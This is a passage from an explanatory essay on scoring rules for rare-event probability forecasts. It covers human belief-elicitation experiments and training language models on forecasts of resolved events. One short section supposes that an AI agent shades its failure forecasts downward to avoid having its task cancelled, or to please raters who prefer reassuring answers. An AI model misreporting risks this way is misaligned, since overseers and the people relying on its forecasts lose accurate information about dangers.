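| 0.001 | Quadratic | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | Gambling, against reference | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.00033 | Quadratic | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.00033 | Log | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.00033 | Gambling, against reference | 1% | 99% | 0% |

Even with 10,000 outcomes, the two proper scores usually couldn't distinguish between forecasts that differed threefold. When 0.001 was right, the log score did better only because it needed earthquakes in twelve bins to favour that forecast, while the quadratic score needed them in thirteen.

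The gambling score did well when the lower forecast was right only because it nearly always favours the lower forecast in this set-up. If the average of the competing forecasts is m, a forecaster who states q receives q/m − 1 when the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1 when it doesn't. The expected reward is

(q − m)(p − m) / (m(1 − m)).

If the other forecasts raise m above p, the factor (p − m) is negative and a lower q gets a higher score. A forecaster whose report hardly affects the average then does best by reporting 0. Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is proper only when exactly two forecasts compete directly, in which case it gives the same average ranking as the quadratic score. It is improper with three or more competitors, or when an evaluator ranks forecasts by how each scored against a common reference.

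A more realistic test took a published five-year forecast for 8,993 areas of Italy as the truth and compared it with copies in which every probability was multiplied by a constant. On average, the quadratic score ranked a copy with probabilities a thousand times too low above one with probabilities four times too high. The log score ranked them the other way round. More generally, for any event less likely than not, the quadratic score ranks a forecast of 0 above every forecast more than twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* treats such rankings as a reason not to trust the score, and argues that the problem grows as the events become more extreme. More data would not change these rankings, because they are based on expected scores.

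Serafini and colleagues also checked the normal approximation by simulating 10,000 sets of outcomes from the Italian forecast. For the log score, intervals meant to contain the true score difference 95% of the time did so between 88% and 96% of the time. For the quadratic score, the intervals were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide, and the team advises against using them. Both kinds of interval also assume that outcomes are independent, but earthquakes cluster, and so do news events. A thousand questions about the same few wars and elections may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

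### Scoring only the disasters that happened

Because there are so few events, people may be inclined to judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, which would make always predicting catastrophe a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and introduce it with the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

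If an evaluator scores forecasts of a yes/no event only when the event happens, false alarms carry no penalty. The reward then rises with the reported probability q under all three rules, so the best report is always 1.

Lerch and colleagues show the same effect with a continuous quantity. In their simulation, a "perfect" forecaster knows the mean of the distribution that generates each outcome, and an "extremist" knows it too but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over 10,000 outcomes, the average log penalty was 1.22 for the perfect forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average penalty of 1.88 compared with 2.30. This reversal disappeared when the outcomes were highly predictable, which catastrophes seldom are.

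A milder version of the mistake is to keep every case but give more weight to the disasters. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Suppose a trainer multiplies the reward by k whenever the event happens. For a yes/no event, the best report under any strictly proper rule becomes

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

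With k = 100, a model that believes a risk is one in a thousand maximizes its reward by stating 9%. Selecting questions by outcome can have the same effect. If a developer kept every disaster in the training data but only one in a hundred of the cases without a disaster, the model would also learn to answer 9%, unless the developer corrected for the selection. This mistake is easy to make because disasters are so scarce in training data.

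Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, an evaluator would collect all the events to which a model gave a probability of about 0.1% and count how many happened. Tichy's example is a supermarket that forecasts average sales for thousands of items. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had too high a forecast, because expected sales are always above zero. This is true even of perfect forecasts, so it is not evidence of bias. Similarly, every disaster that happens had a forecast below 1. An evaluator can safely emphasise small probabilities through a proper scoring rule's weight function, which depends on the probability and not on the outcome.

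### What calibration error hides

Expected calibration error also groups forecasts by their predicted probability, but the usual groups are far too wide for rare events. With ten groups of equal width, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1, so it puts forecasts of one in a million together with forecasts of one in eleven.

Suppose a model states 0 for a large set of events whose probabilities average 0.5%. About 0.5% of the events will happen, so the calibration error is only about 0.005. The model has called events impossible that happen about once in 200 cases, yet its error would look excellent next to GPT-OSS-120B's 0.110 on news questions before forecasting training. If the test set also contains more likely events, the forecasts of 0 add even less to the calibration error, because the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin is weighted by the bin's share of the forecasts.

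Errors inside a bin can also cancel. Suppose half the events have a 1% chance and the model states 0.1%, while the other half have a 0.1% chance and the model states 1%. The average forecast and the expected frequency are both 0.55%, so the calibration error is zero apart from sampling noise, even though every forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

The same problem arises with confidence in answers. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high, a model that gives uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low calibration error. A model that is right 99.5% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.005, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers might be wrong.

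*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin, for risk-averse applications. This metric does little for rare events, because when a model understates their probability, the gap can't exceed their frequency, and some other bin will usually have a larger one. For questions with several possible answers, Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that the most common form of calibration considers only the most probable answer. It therefore ignores a small probability on a disastrous alternative, though Lane points out that such alternatives can matter greatly in safety-critical uses.

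Narrower bins, such as ones with boundaries at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, would help as long as the evaluator compared frequencies with forecasts by ratio instead of by subtraction. But sample size would again be a problem. Even with 10,000 forecasts of 0.001, only about ten of the events would happen if the forecasts were right, and the observed frequency would typically be about a third too high or too low.

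### A loss for very small probabilities

If the evaluator knows the true probabilities, the noise from individual outcomes disappears. In this setting, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, set out to compare methods for estimating how often a small language model, given random input, would choose a particular token (a word or word fragment) next. The probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier work had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which becomes infinite when a method estimates 0, as some often did.

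Their replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, is the expected loss of a proper rule whose weight function is

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α).

The small positive number ε keeps the weight finite at zero, so the loss for stating 0 is also finite. With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used for that setting, the loss for stating 0 for a one-in-a-million event is about 360 times the loss for stating one in ten million. A smaller ε would make this penalty larger.

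The exponent α sets the penalty for understating a probability relative to the penalty for overstating it by the same factor. The table shows this for tenfold errors, ignoring the small effect of ε.

| α | Rule with the same weights near zero | Penalty for stating p/10, relative to stating 10p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quadratic | 0.01 |
| 1 | Log | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | Boosting rule described by Buja and colleagues | 1 |
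| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 4.8 |
| 3 | – | 100 |

At α = 1.5, the rule penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, and the loss without ε simplifies to 2(√p − √q)²/√q. Parulekar and Liu suggest this setting for neutral comparisons and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The rule is proper at every setting, so α changes only the ranking of imperfect estimates.

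The size of the penalty for underestimates, set by α, changed which method ranked higher in the experiments. They compared a new method, which searches a model's internal activations for rarer and rarer cases, with an older one that recombines parts of recorded activations. The new method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and the older method tended to overestimate. At α = 1.5, the new method had the lower loss on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods roughly tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the older method had the lower loss because its overestimates avoided the heavier penalty. The same reversal appeared under existing measures, so it isn't specific to the new loss. An evaluator has to decide how heavily to penalize underestimates before comparing the methods.

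The loss compares each estimate with the event's known probability, p. When Parulekar and Liu average the loss over many events, they multiply each loss by p^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error counts about equally for a one-in-100,000 event and a one-in-a-billion event. They took the true probabilities from earlier researchers, who had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. That many runs would produce only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, so the standard error would be nearly half the probability.

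Evaluators can measure true probabilities this way only for events they can repeat. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did so for harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampling 10,000 responses from a model to each of 313 harmful requests. Evaluators can't repeat a year at a dam to see how often it fails, so they can judge forecasts of real disasters only by whether the disasters happened.

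## Why forecasters shade their reports

A forecaster who calls one-in-a-thousand events impossible can go undetected for thousands of outcomes. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about the average score has no reason to do this. But people also care what clients and employers think of their forecasts, and many dislike uncertain pay. Either concern can give them a reason to shade their forecasts, and the three rules differ in how well they discourage it.

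### A penalty for sounding alarming

Suppose a forecaster who states q for the failure of a dam loses an extra b × q, because the dam's owner dislikes alarming numbers. Under the quadratic rule the expected reward becomes

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) − bq.

The expected reward has slope −2(q − p) − b in the report q, so it is highest at q = p − b/2. Once b reaches 2p, the best report is 0.

For any proper rule, raising the report q changes the expected score at the rate (p − q)w(q). The best report is where this rate equals the outside incentive b, which gives q = p − b/w(q). The spherical rule's weight w(q) is about 1 near zero, so the best report is about p − b. The log rule's weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which gives p − q = bq(1 − q), so for small q the best report is about p/(1 + b). The outside incentive therefore subtracts a fixed amount from the report under the quadratic and spherical rules,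 however small p is, but only divides it by a number close to 1 under the log rule.

The table gives the best reports when p = 0.001. In the last row, b is negative, as it might be for a forecaster who fears blame for a missed disaster and so gains by reporting a higher probability.

| Outside incentive | Quadratic | Spherical | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0009998 |
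| b = 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.000998 |
| b = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00083 |
| b = −0.04 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.00104 |

Part of the difference comes from the units of the two rewards. Doubling the quadratic reward gives it the same weight as the log rule at even odds, which raises the best report for b = 0.002 from 0 to 0.0005. But to raise it to 0.000998, a trainer would have to multiply the quadratic reward by about 500, on questions about ordinary events as well as rare ones.

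The log rule protects less well against shading when the outside penalty is a lump sum. Suppose the owner's displeasure amounts to a flat penalty of 0.002 for any report above 0.0001. Reporting 0.0001 avoids the whole penalty and lowers the expected log score by only 0.0014, so the forecaster does better by understating the risk tenfold. A log reward with a floor of 0.001 doesn't prevent understatement either, because the report that maximizes the expected reward for this risk is already 0.

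The best report described above is derived, not observed in models. With b = 0.002 under the quadratic rule, moving the report from 0.001 to 0 gains a millionth of a point on average. Training may never pick up a difference that small, or the equally small reward for honesty, so in practice something else would probably determine the model's answer.

### Dislike of risk

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function U, which turns a payment into the value a person places on it. For a risk-averse person U flattens as payments grow, so an extra dollar matters more to them when they have little. Write S₁ for the score if the event happens and S₀ for the score if it doesn't. The forecaster now maximizes

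pU(S₁) + (1 − p)U(S₀).

Under a proper rule, S₁ rises with q at the rate (1 − q)w(q), and S₀ falls at the rate qw(q). Setting the slope of the expected utility to zero makes the weight function cancel, which leaves

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × U′(S₁)/U′(S₀).

The stated odds are the honest odds multiplied by a ratio of marginal utilities. For a rare event, S₁ is the lower payment and S₀ the higher one. A risk-averse forecaster values an extra dollar more when the payment is low, so the ratio is above 1 and the forecaster overstates the risk, giving up some of S₀ to raise S₁. *Lossed in translation*, a paper on recovering beliefs from loss-averse people, credits Winkler and Murphy (1970) with showing that risk aversion pulls reports away from 0 and 1. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, extend the result to every proper rule that pays the same for a report of one half whether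 or not the event happens, which includes all three rules here.

For a forecaster with utility U(x) = −e^(−x) and rewards in their usual units, the ratio of marginal utilities under the log rule is (1 − q)/q, so the stated odds are the square root of the honest odds. If p = 0.01, the honest odds are 1 to 99, but the forecaster states odds of about 1 to 10, a probability of 9.1%. Under the quadratic rule, the ratio is e^(1 − 2q), which is at most e (about 2.7).

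| Believed probability | Quadratic | Spherical | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 3.1% |

The log rule, under which the alarm penalty distorted reports least, does worst here. Its penalty for a surprise has no limit, so a forecaster with this utility function overstates the risk by a larger factor as the event gets rarer, reaching thirtyfold for a one-in-a-thousand risk. The ranking depends on the utility function, though. Armantier and Treich's formula for the spherical rule covers another common family of utility functions, and one of these, U(x) = ln x, also produces a report of 9.1% for a 1% risk. A forecaster with that utility can't bear a payment near zero, and the spherical rule pays almost nothing when an event happens that the forecaster thought very unlikely.

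Forecasters who enjoy risk instead understate the probability of rare events. With U(x) = e^x, the log rule becomes the naive reward introduced earlier, because e^(ln q) = q. A forecaster with this utility reports a probability of 0 for any event that is less likely than not.

The forecaster may also gain or lose money from the event itself. This does not affect the report of someone who cares only about average pay, because the report cannot change that gain or loss. But a risk-averse forecaster who owns a house below the dam has a reason to report a higher risk, because a higher forecast pays more if the dam fails and destroys the house. With U(x) = −e^(−x), losing one extra point when the dam fails raises the report for a 1% risk under the quadratic rule from 2.5% to 6.2%. Gaining one point instead would bring the report back to almost exactly 1%, so the distortions from risk aversion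 and from the stake in the event can cancel and make the forecaster look honest.

### What people did when scores became money

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where a favourable exchange rate let them offer large payments. Each participant considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they picked one of 149 rows in a table. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The payments followed the quadratic rule, so picking a row amounted to reporting a probability, though the instructions described the task as a choice of payments. One randomly drawn event determined the pay.

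The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Other groups either could earn ten times as much, received a flat fee whatever they chose, received a bonus if the event happened, or could bet up to 2,000 francs on it. The figures below are calculated from the curves Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers for the simplest events.

| Group | Response to a 3% event | Response to a 90% event |
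|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 84% |
| Ten times the payments | 33% | 67% |
| Imaginary payments, flat fee | 5% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 if the event happens | 13% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 if the event happens | 16% | 74% |
| Bet that returns double | 19% | 78% |
| Bet that returns four times the stake | 17% | 73% |

Higher pay made the reports much worse. When the top prize was a little above a graduate's monthly starting salary, participants moved towards the rows that paid about the same either way. In theory, the effect of higher pay depends on whether people become more or less cautious, relative to the sums involved, as those sums grow, and these participants apparently became more cautious. The group with imaginary payments had the smallest bias but the noisiest answers, and more often ranked a less likely event above a more likely one.

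The bonuses lowered reports for likely events, as risk aversion predicts. Someone who will receive a bonus if the event happens can even out their income by choosing a row that pays more if it doesn't. But for the 3% event, neither bonus made a statistically detectable difference. The larger bonus should have pushed every report below the true probability, but the fitted response to the 3% event was still about five times too high. So textbook risk aversion can't fully explain the overstatement.

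In theory, when a risk-averse person can also bet on the event, there is a range of beliefs over which they should adjust only the bet and keep their report constant. That report is 50% for a bet that returns double the stake and 25% for one that returns four times the stake. Reports in the betting groups did become flatter, but they did not stay constant, and on average people bet something even on the least likely events. Participants also tended to bet heavily on likely events while lowering their forecasts, using the scoring rule as insurance against losing the bet.

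### The log and quadratic rules compared

Armantier and Treich used only the quadratic rule. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, compared it with the log rule and the naive linear reward, assigning a third of 48 Princeton students to each. The students watched recordings of pairs of players in a simple two-choice game, and each made 35 forecasts of a player's next move. Because the log penalty can be infinite for forecasts of 0% or 100%, Palfrey and Wang limited all forecasts to between 10% and 90%.

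| Rule | Average distance from 50% | Forecasts of exactly 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.4 points | 33.2% |
| Quadratic | 16.4 points | 19.6% |
| Log | 10.2 points | 2.5% |

The linear reward produced the most extreme forecasts, as expected. Forecasts also differed between the log and quadratic rules, although both are proper and people who maximized their average pay would have given the same forecasts under either. Risk aversion could explain some of this gap, but probably not most. For a forecast of 30%, the difference between the payment for a hit and for a miss was 38 cents under the log rule and 40 cents under the quadratic, so a cautious person had about equal reason to move towards the middle. The log rule put more at risk only near the ends of the scale, with a difference of 99 cents against 80 at a forecast of 10%. Perhaps the students avoided the part of the scale where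 the losses looked alarming.

Palfrey and Wang couldn't tell whether the more cautious forecasts were less honest, because they didn't know what the students believed. The bold forecasts were overconfident. When students under the quadratic rule gave a move a probability of 10%, the lowest they could state, players made that move 36% of the time. Under the log rule, players made the moves given the lowest probability 30% of the time, but there were only ten such forecasts. The game's moves were close to a coin toss, so moving forecasts towards 50% made them more accurate. With rare events, the same shift would make them less accurate.

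Designers of training for human forecasters have their own reasons for avoiding the log rule. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) wanted to limit how much users of an online training program could lose on a single forecast, partly because users who can't recover from one very bad score may stop caring about the rest. He based this on experience with users, not a controlled comparison.

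### Paying in lottery tickets

If forecasters shade their reports because their utility function is curved, an experimenter can remove the effect by paying them in chances to win a fixed prize. When the prize is $8 and the alternative is nothing, expected utility is a straight line in the chance of winning, whatever the shape of U. The usual version converts the quadratic score into a chance of winning, so a report of q gives a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then report honestly. Armantier and Treich point out that this also works when people have a stake in the event, but only if the stake itself pays out in chances to win the prize, which can't be arranged for a stake such as a house below a dam.

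Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the method works in practice. Participants at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, learned the exact chance that the computer had picked the red one, such as 2 in 10, and then had to state that chance. The honest answer was on the screen, so any other number was a false report. About 60 people took part under each set of instructions.

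| Information about the payments | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|
| Told that honesty pays best, and shown the chances of winning for each report | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 39.8% |
| Told only that honesty pays best | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives more than doubled the rate of false reports. Among people who saw them, just over half of the false reports lay between the true chance and 50%, and the average false report was 17 points from the true chance. Participants' attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, didn't predict who would misreport. In another treatment, people learned their chances of winning only after each round, and the rate of false reports rose from 20% in the first two rounds to about 40% in the last two. In those last two rounds, more of the false reports moved towards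 the nearer extreme than towards 50%, which doesn't fit a simple preference for safe answers.

The displayed numbers make shading look attractive. When the chance of red is 80%, honestly reporting 80% gives an 84% overall chance of the prize, and reporting 70% gives 83%. The false report lowers the overall chance by one percentage point but raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn turns out to be blue. Some participants described this tradeoff in a survey afterwards, and a few noticed that reporting 50% guarantees a 75% chance whichever color the urn is.

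The trade looks even better for rarer events. Someone who believes a risk is one in a thousand and reports it honestly has a 99.9% chance of winning overall, but only a 0.2% chance if the event happens. Reporting 5% instead lowers the overall chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the expected loss from shading a report near zero is tiny under the quadratic rule, and it raises the chance of winning if the event happens to nearly 10%.

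Shading like this can also hide differences between people. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of competition in which men had been more overconfident than women about their rank in a tournament. The difference appeared again in participants' reports when they didn't see the numerical incentives, but not when they did. With the incentives shown, the difference in confidence also no longer seemed to help explain why more men chose to compete.

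Danz and colleagues' result shows that people still shade their answers towards the middle when they are paid in lottery tickets, which in theory should make risk aversion irrelevant. It doesn't show that tickets are worse than money, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which tickets outperformed the ordinary quadratic rule. Of the three sets of instructions in the table, the one that worked best told people it was in their interest to answer honestly and left out the numbers. Participants had to take some of this on trust, but only one of 60 asked for the details.

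### Correcting the reports afterwards

Another approach is to adjust the payments to cancel the distortion. If the experimenter knows U, they can apply its inverse to each score and pay the result, so that the utility of the payment equals the original score. *Lossed in translation* traces this idea to Winkler in 1969, and notes a more troublesome pattern that it doesn't fix, an excess of reports at exactly 50%. In Palfrey and Wang's experiment, about 30% of forecasts were at 50% under all three rules.

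*A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) presents a correction for shaded reports that doesn't depend on the standard theory of utility. Each person first reports probabilities for events whose true probabilities are known, such as dice rolls. The experimenter fits a curve relating the true probabilities to the reported ones. The same curve is then used to infer what the person believes from their reports about events whose probabilities nobody knows, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.

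Reading the curve backwards, from report to belief, can in principle recover small probabilities. By the control group's curve in Ouagadougou, a report of 10% would mean a belief of 3%. But this works only where the curve is steep enough, and near zero it may not be. In the group with the highest payments, the fitted responses to events of 3% and 5% were 33% and 35%, while individual answers scattered by about ten percentage points, so no correction could tell those two beliefs apart from a single answer.

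The curve also depends on how hard the probability is to work out. Armantier and Treich described the same ten probabilities in three ways. The simplest description was of a number between 1 and 100 falling in some range. The hardest involved the sum of two dice, which is still much easier to work out than whether a dam will fail. In the control group, the fitted response to a 3% event was 10% for the simplest description and 22% for the hardest. An experimenter who calibrated on the simple events would interpret that 22% as a belief of about 14%, nearly five times the true probability.

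Experimenters have also tried simpler remedies. Many pay smaller amounts, since utility is nearly linear over small sums. In the earlier example, cutting the payments to a tenth lowers the report under the quadratic rule for a 1% risk from 2.5% to 1.1%. But Armantier and Treich prove that a partial cut can make the bias worse for some utility functions, and small payments also give people little reason to think hard. To deal with outside stakes, some researchers pay people at random for either their forecast or their other decision, but never both. Armantier and Treich considered this promising but mostly unproven. They thought an experimenter who cares more about avoiding bias than about reducing noise might do better to offer no reward for accuracy.

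### How little of this concerns rare events

None of these experiments included an event with a probability of 1% or less. The smallest probability was 3% in Ouagadougou and 20% in the urn experiment, and Palfrey and Wang's students couldn't report a probability below 10%. The lowest report in the Ouagadougou table was 0.67%, so nobody there could have answered honestly about a one-in-a-thousand event.

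There is fairly good evidence that people paid by the quadratic rule overstate probabilities of 3% and 5%, but the cause isn't established. Risk aversion, difficulty with the arithmetic and a general attraction to the middle of a scale would all produce this overstatement, but their effects might be quite different at one in a thousand. In the example with U(x) = −e^(−x), risk aversion multiplies small odds by at most 2.7 under the quadratic rule, whereas an attraction to the middle might add several percentage points however small the risk. People might also round very small risks down to zero, which these experiments could not have detected. The prediction that risk-averse forecasters overstate rare events most under the log rule still rests on calculation alone, because nobody has compared the log and quadratic rules in people forecasting events with probabilities below 10%.

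### What carries over to a language model

A language model in training has no money, so the diminishing value of each extra dollar doesn't apply to it. Standard training algorithms aim to maximize average reward, which makes the trained model risk-neutral by design, at least towards that reward. Most of the human evidence on risk aversion therefore gives no direct reason to expect a model to overstate rare events.

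The formula for the stated odds still applies if a trainer changes the reward after scoring. Compressing large penalties makes an extra point matter less when the score is already bad, as it does for someone who enjoys risk, so it favours understating rare events. Exponentiating a log score to keep it between 0 and 1 gives the naive linear reward again. Group normalisation can cause a related distortion because it divides by the spread of rewards, which differs between events and non-events.

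Outside incentives carry over to language models more directly, because developers usually train a model on several rewards. One may come from human preferences, which also affect how confident models sound, and raters may slightly prefer a reassuring answer to an alarming one. If the developer adds that reward to a quadratic score, the sum has the same form as the example with b, and even a very weak preference is enough to lower the best report for a rare event to 0. A preference for cautious warnings would raise it instead. If the developer trains on the two rewards in separate stages, the equation is different, but the later stage can still undo what the model learned in the earlier one.

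A stake in the event matters less for a risk-neutral model than for a homeowner. If an agent's later reward depends on whether a server fails, but not on the forecast, an honest forecast still earns the highest expected reward. The agent can gain from shading its forecast when the forecast affects what happens next. If it states a high chance of failure, it might have its task cancelled and lose the reward for finishing it. This is again a penalty for sounding alarming, often a lump sum.

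Models may also have picked up human reporting habits without the motives behind them. They learn from text written by people who round, hedge and prefer moderate numbers, and a quadratic reward does very little to correct these habits when probabilities are near zero. One inexpensive test, suggested by the urn experiment, is to ask a model for a probability it already knows, with and without an explanation of the scoring rule in the prompt, and see whether the answer changes.

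## Training experiments on forecasts of real events

Scoring rules often differ so little for rare events that the differences might have no effect in training, so calculation alone isn't enough to predict what a trained model will do. Turtel and colleagues ran what appears to be the only experiment that trains one language model under several proper rules and compares the results on real events. Two of the five authors are academics who study human forecasting, Ville Satopää of INSEAD and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania. The other three work for Lightning Rod Labs, which generates forecasting questions and training data, and they built the questions with its proprietary software. The company has an interest in showing that training on resolved events works, but no obvious interest in which rule performs best.

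### Five rewards for the same model

The experiment used the log, quadratic and spherical scoring rules, plus Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) from the beta family of Buja and colleagues. All five runs started from the same copy of GPT-OSS-120B and used the same 7,076 training questions and learning rate, with 200 training steps and eight rollouts per question. The questions covered politics, economics, business, science and sport, with forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days. Turtel and colleagues then sampled five forecasts from each model for each of the 965 test questions.

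| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE | Ranking ability | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Quadratic | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
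| None (base model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Ranking ability is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

Training with each reward improved the base model's Brier score, and the improvement was statistically significant in every case, though only narrowly so for Beta(8,8). The differences between the trained models were much smaller. The quadratic-trained and log-trained models both improved on the base model by about 0.02, and the quadratic-trained model beat the log-trained one by 0.0005.

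Only the models trained on the log and quadratic rules scored best on their own rule. The quadratic-trained model had the best spherical and Beta(8,8) scores, and the log-trained model had the best Beta(2,8) score. The ranking also depends on how the evaluator uses the five samples. The Beta(2,8)-trained model had the best Brier and log scores with a single forecast per question, but the quadratic-trained model came first on both with the median of the five forecasts.

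Turtel and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate separately for each reward, and the rewards were on different scales. The worst possible reward for a valid forecast was about −6.9 under the log rule, −1 under the quadratic and −0.5 under Beta(8,8). Some of the differences may therefore come from the size of the rewards rather than from where each rule puts its weight. The models also ended up doing different amounts of reasoning, with the longest responses about seven times as long as the shortest.

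### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score even if one tends to forecast too high and the other is right on average but erratic. To separate these errors, Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that Satopää, Tetlock and others had developed for human forecasters. It splits a difference in Brier score into bias, information and noise. Bias is the tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the base model's Brier score. A negative number means that training made that part worse.

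| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Quadratic | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Under every rule, more than half of the estimated gain came from reduced bias. All the trained models also gave low probabilities more often than the base model did. Only 27% of the training events happened, so the models probably learned mainly that news questions resolve to yes less often than the base model predicted. A general downward shift like this would lower a forecast of 5% whether the evidence supported 3% or 10%.

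The log-trained model reduced noise the most, and the quadratic-trained model gained the most information, narrowly ahead of the Beta(8,8) model. The quadratic and Beta(8,8) models also wrote the longest responses, so they may have got more information from the news summaries simply by reasoning for longer. The experiment doesn't show whether the longer reasoning was caused by the shape of the reward or arose by chance in those runs.

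### Three more runs for the log and quadratic rules

The result of a single training run depends a lot on chance, because the model samples its responses at random. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained three models with the log reward and three with the quadratic reward, changing only the random seed between models with the same reward.

| Measure | Log-trained, average (range) | Quadratic-trained, average (range) |
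|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1651 (0.1638 to 0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635 to 0.1682) |
| Log score | −0.5126 (−0.5184 to −0.5096) | −0.5242 (−0.5268 to −0.5195) |
| ECE | 0.043 (0.031 to 0.063) | 0.066 (0.059 to 0.073) |
| Ranking ability | 0.740 (0.735 to 0.743) | 0.740 (0.733 to 0.752) |

The three log-trained models had a slightly better Brier score on average than the three quadratic-trained models, even though the quadratic-trained models were trained on that measure. But the gap of 0.0011 is much smaller than the spread between seeds, so it doesn't show that the log rule is better at reducing squared error. On the log score, all three log-trained models beat all three quadratic-trained ones. This is somewhat stronger evidence, since it would happen one time in twenty if the rule made no difference.

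The breakdown into bias, information and noise replicated better than the overall ranking. Across the three seeds, the quadratic-trained models again had more information, while the log-trained models again had less noise and also had less bias.

The average gap in log score was about ten times the gap in Brier score, which suggests that the quadratic-trained models did worse mainly on forecasts near 0% or 100%. A small error at a probability q adds about 1/(2q(1 − q)) times as much to the expected log loss as to the expected quadratic loss, and this ratio is 2 at even odds and about 10 at 5% or 95%. The observed ratio is very rough, however, because the gap in Brier score was so small and uncertain. The original runs fit the same pattern, with the quadratic-trained model doing better on the Brier score but worse on the log score. Taking the median of five forecasts removed its disadvantage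 on the log score, so the cause may have been occasional extreme forecasts rather than a consistent tendency to go too low or too high.

### Few rare events, and no results for them

Even if the hint about the ends of the scale is right, it concerns probabilities of around 5%. Turtel and colleagues give no separate results for forecasts below 1% or for events that rare. About 28% of the test events happened, and the published calibration errors use ten bins, which are too wide to show errors at such low probabilities.

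A model could easily make large errors about rare events with little effect on the averages in the tables. Suppose 100 of the 965 test questions had concerned events with a 0.1% chance of happening, and a model had given each of them a 1% chance. Its expected Brier score would have been worse by 0.000008, which wouldn't show at four decimal places. Its expected log score would have been worse by 0.0007, less than a tenth of the spread between the log-trained seeds.

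The training also offered little chance to learn about such events. With 32 questions in each batch, 200 steps cover 6,400 questions. If a tenth of them had concerned one-in-a-thousand events, there would have been a 53% chance that none of those events happened. In that case, every update on those questions would have favoured lower forecasts.

Turtel and colleagues also raised any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 before computing the reward, so stating 0 earned the same reward as stating 0.001 under every rule. They point out that, with this limit, the log reward penalizes overconfident low forecasts less than it otherwise would. The experiment therefore doesn't test the unlimited penalty that most distinguishes the log rule from the others.

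### What the beta rewards emphasise

Beta(2,8) looks like the reward best suited to the problem. Turtel and colleagues describe it as putting more weight on errors at lower probabilities, and compared with Beta(8,8) it does. A beta rule's weight function is proportional to q^(α − 1) × (1 − q)^(β − 1), where α and β are the two numbers in its name. For Beta(2,8) this gives

w(q) = 72q(1 − q)⁷.

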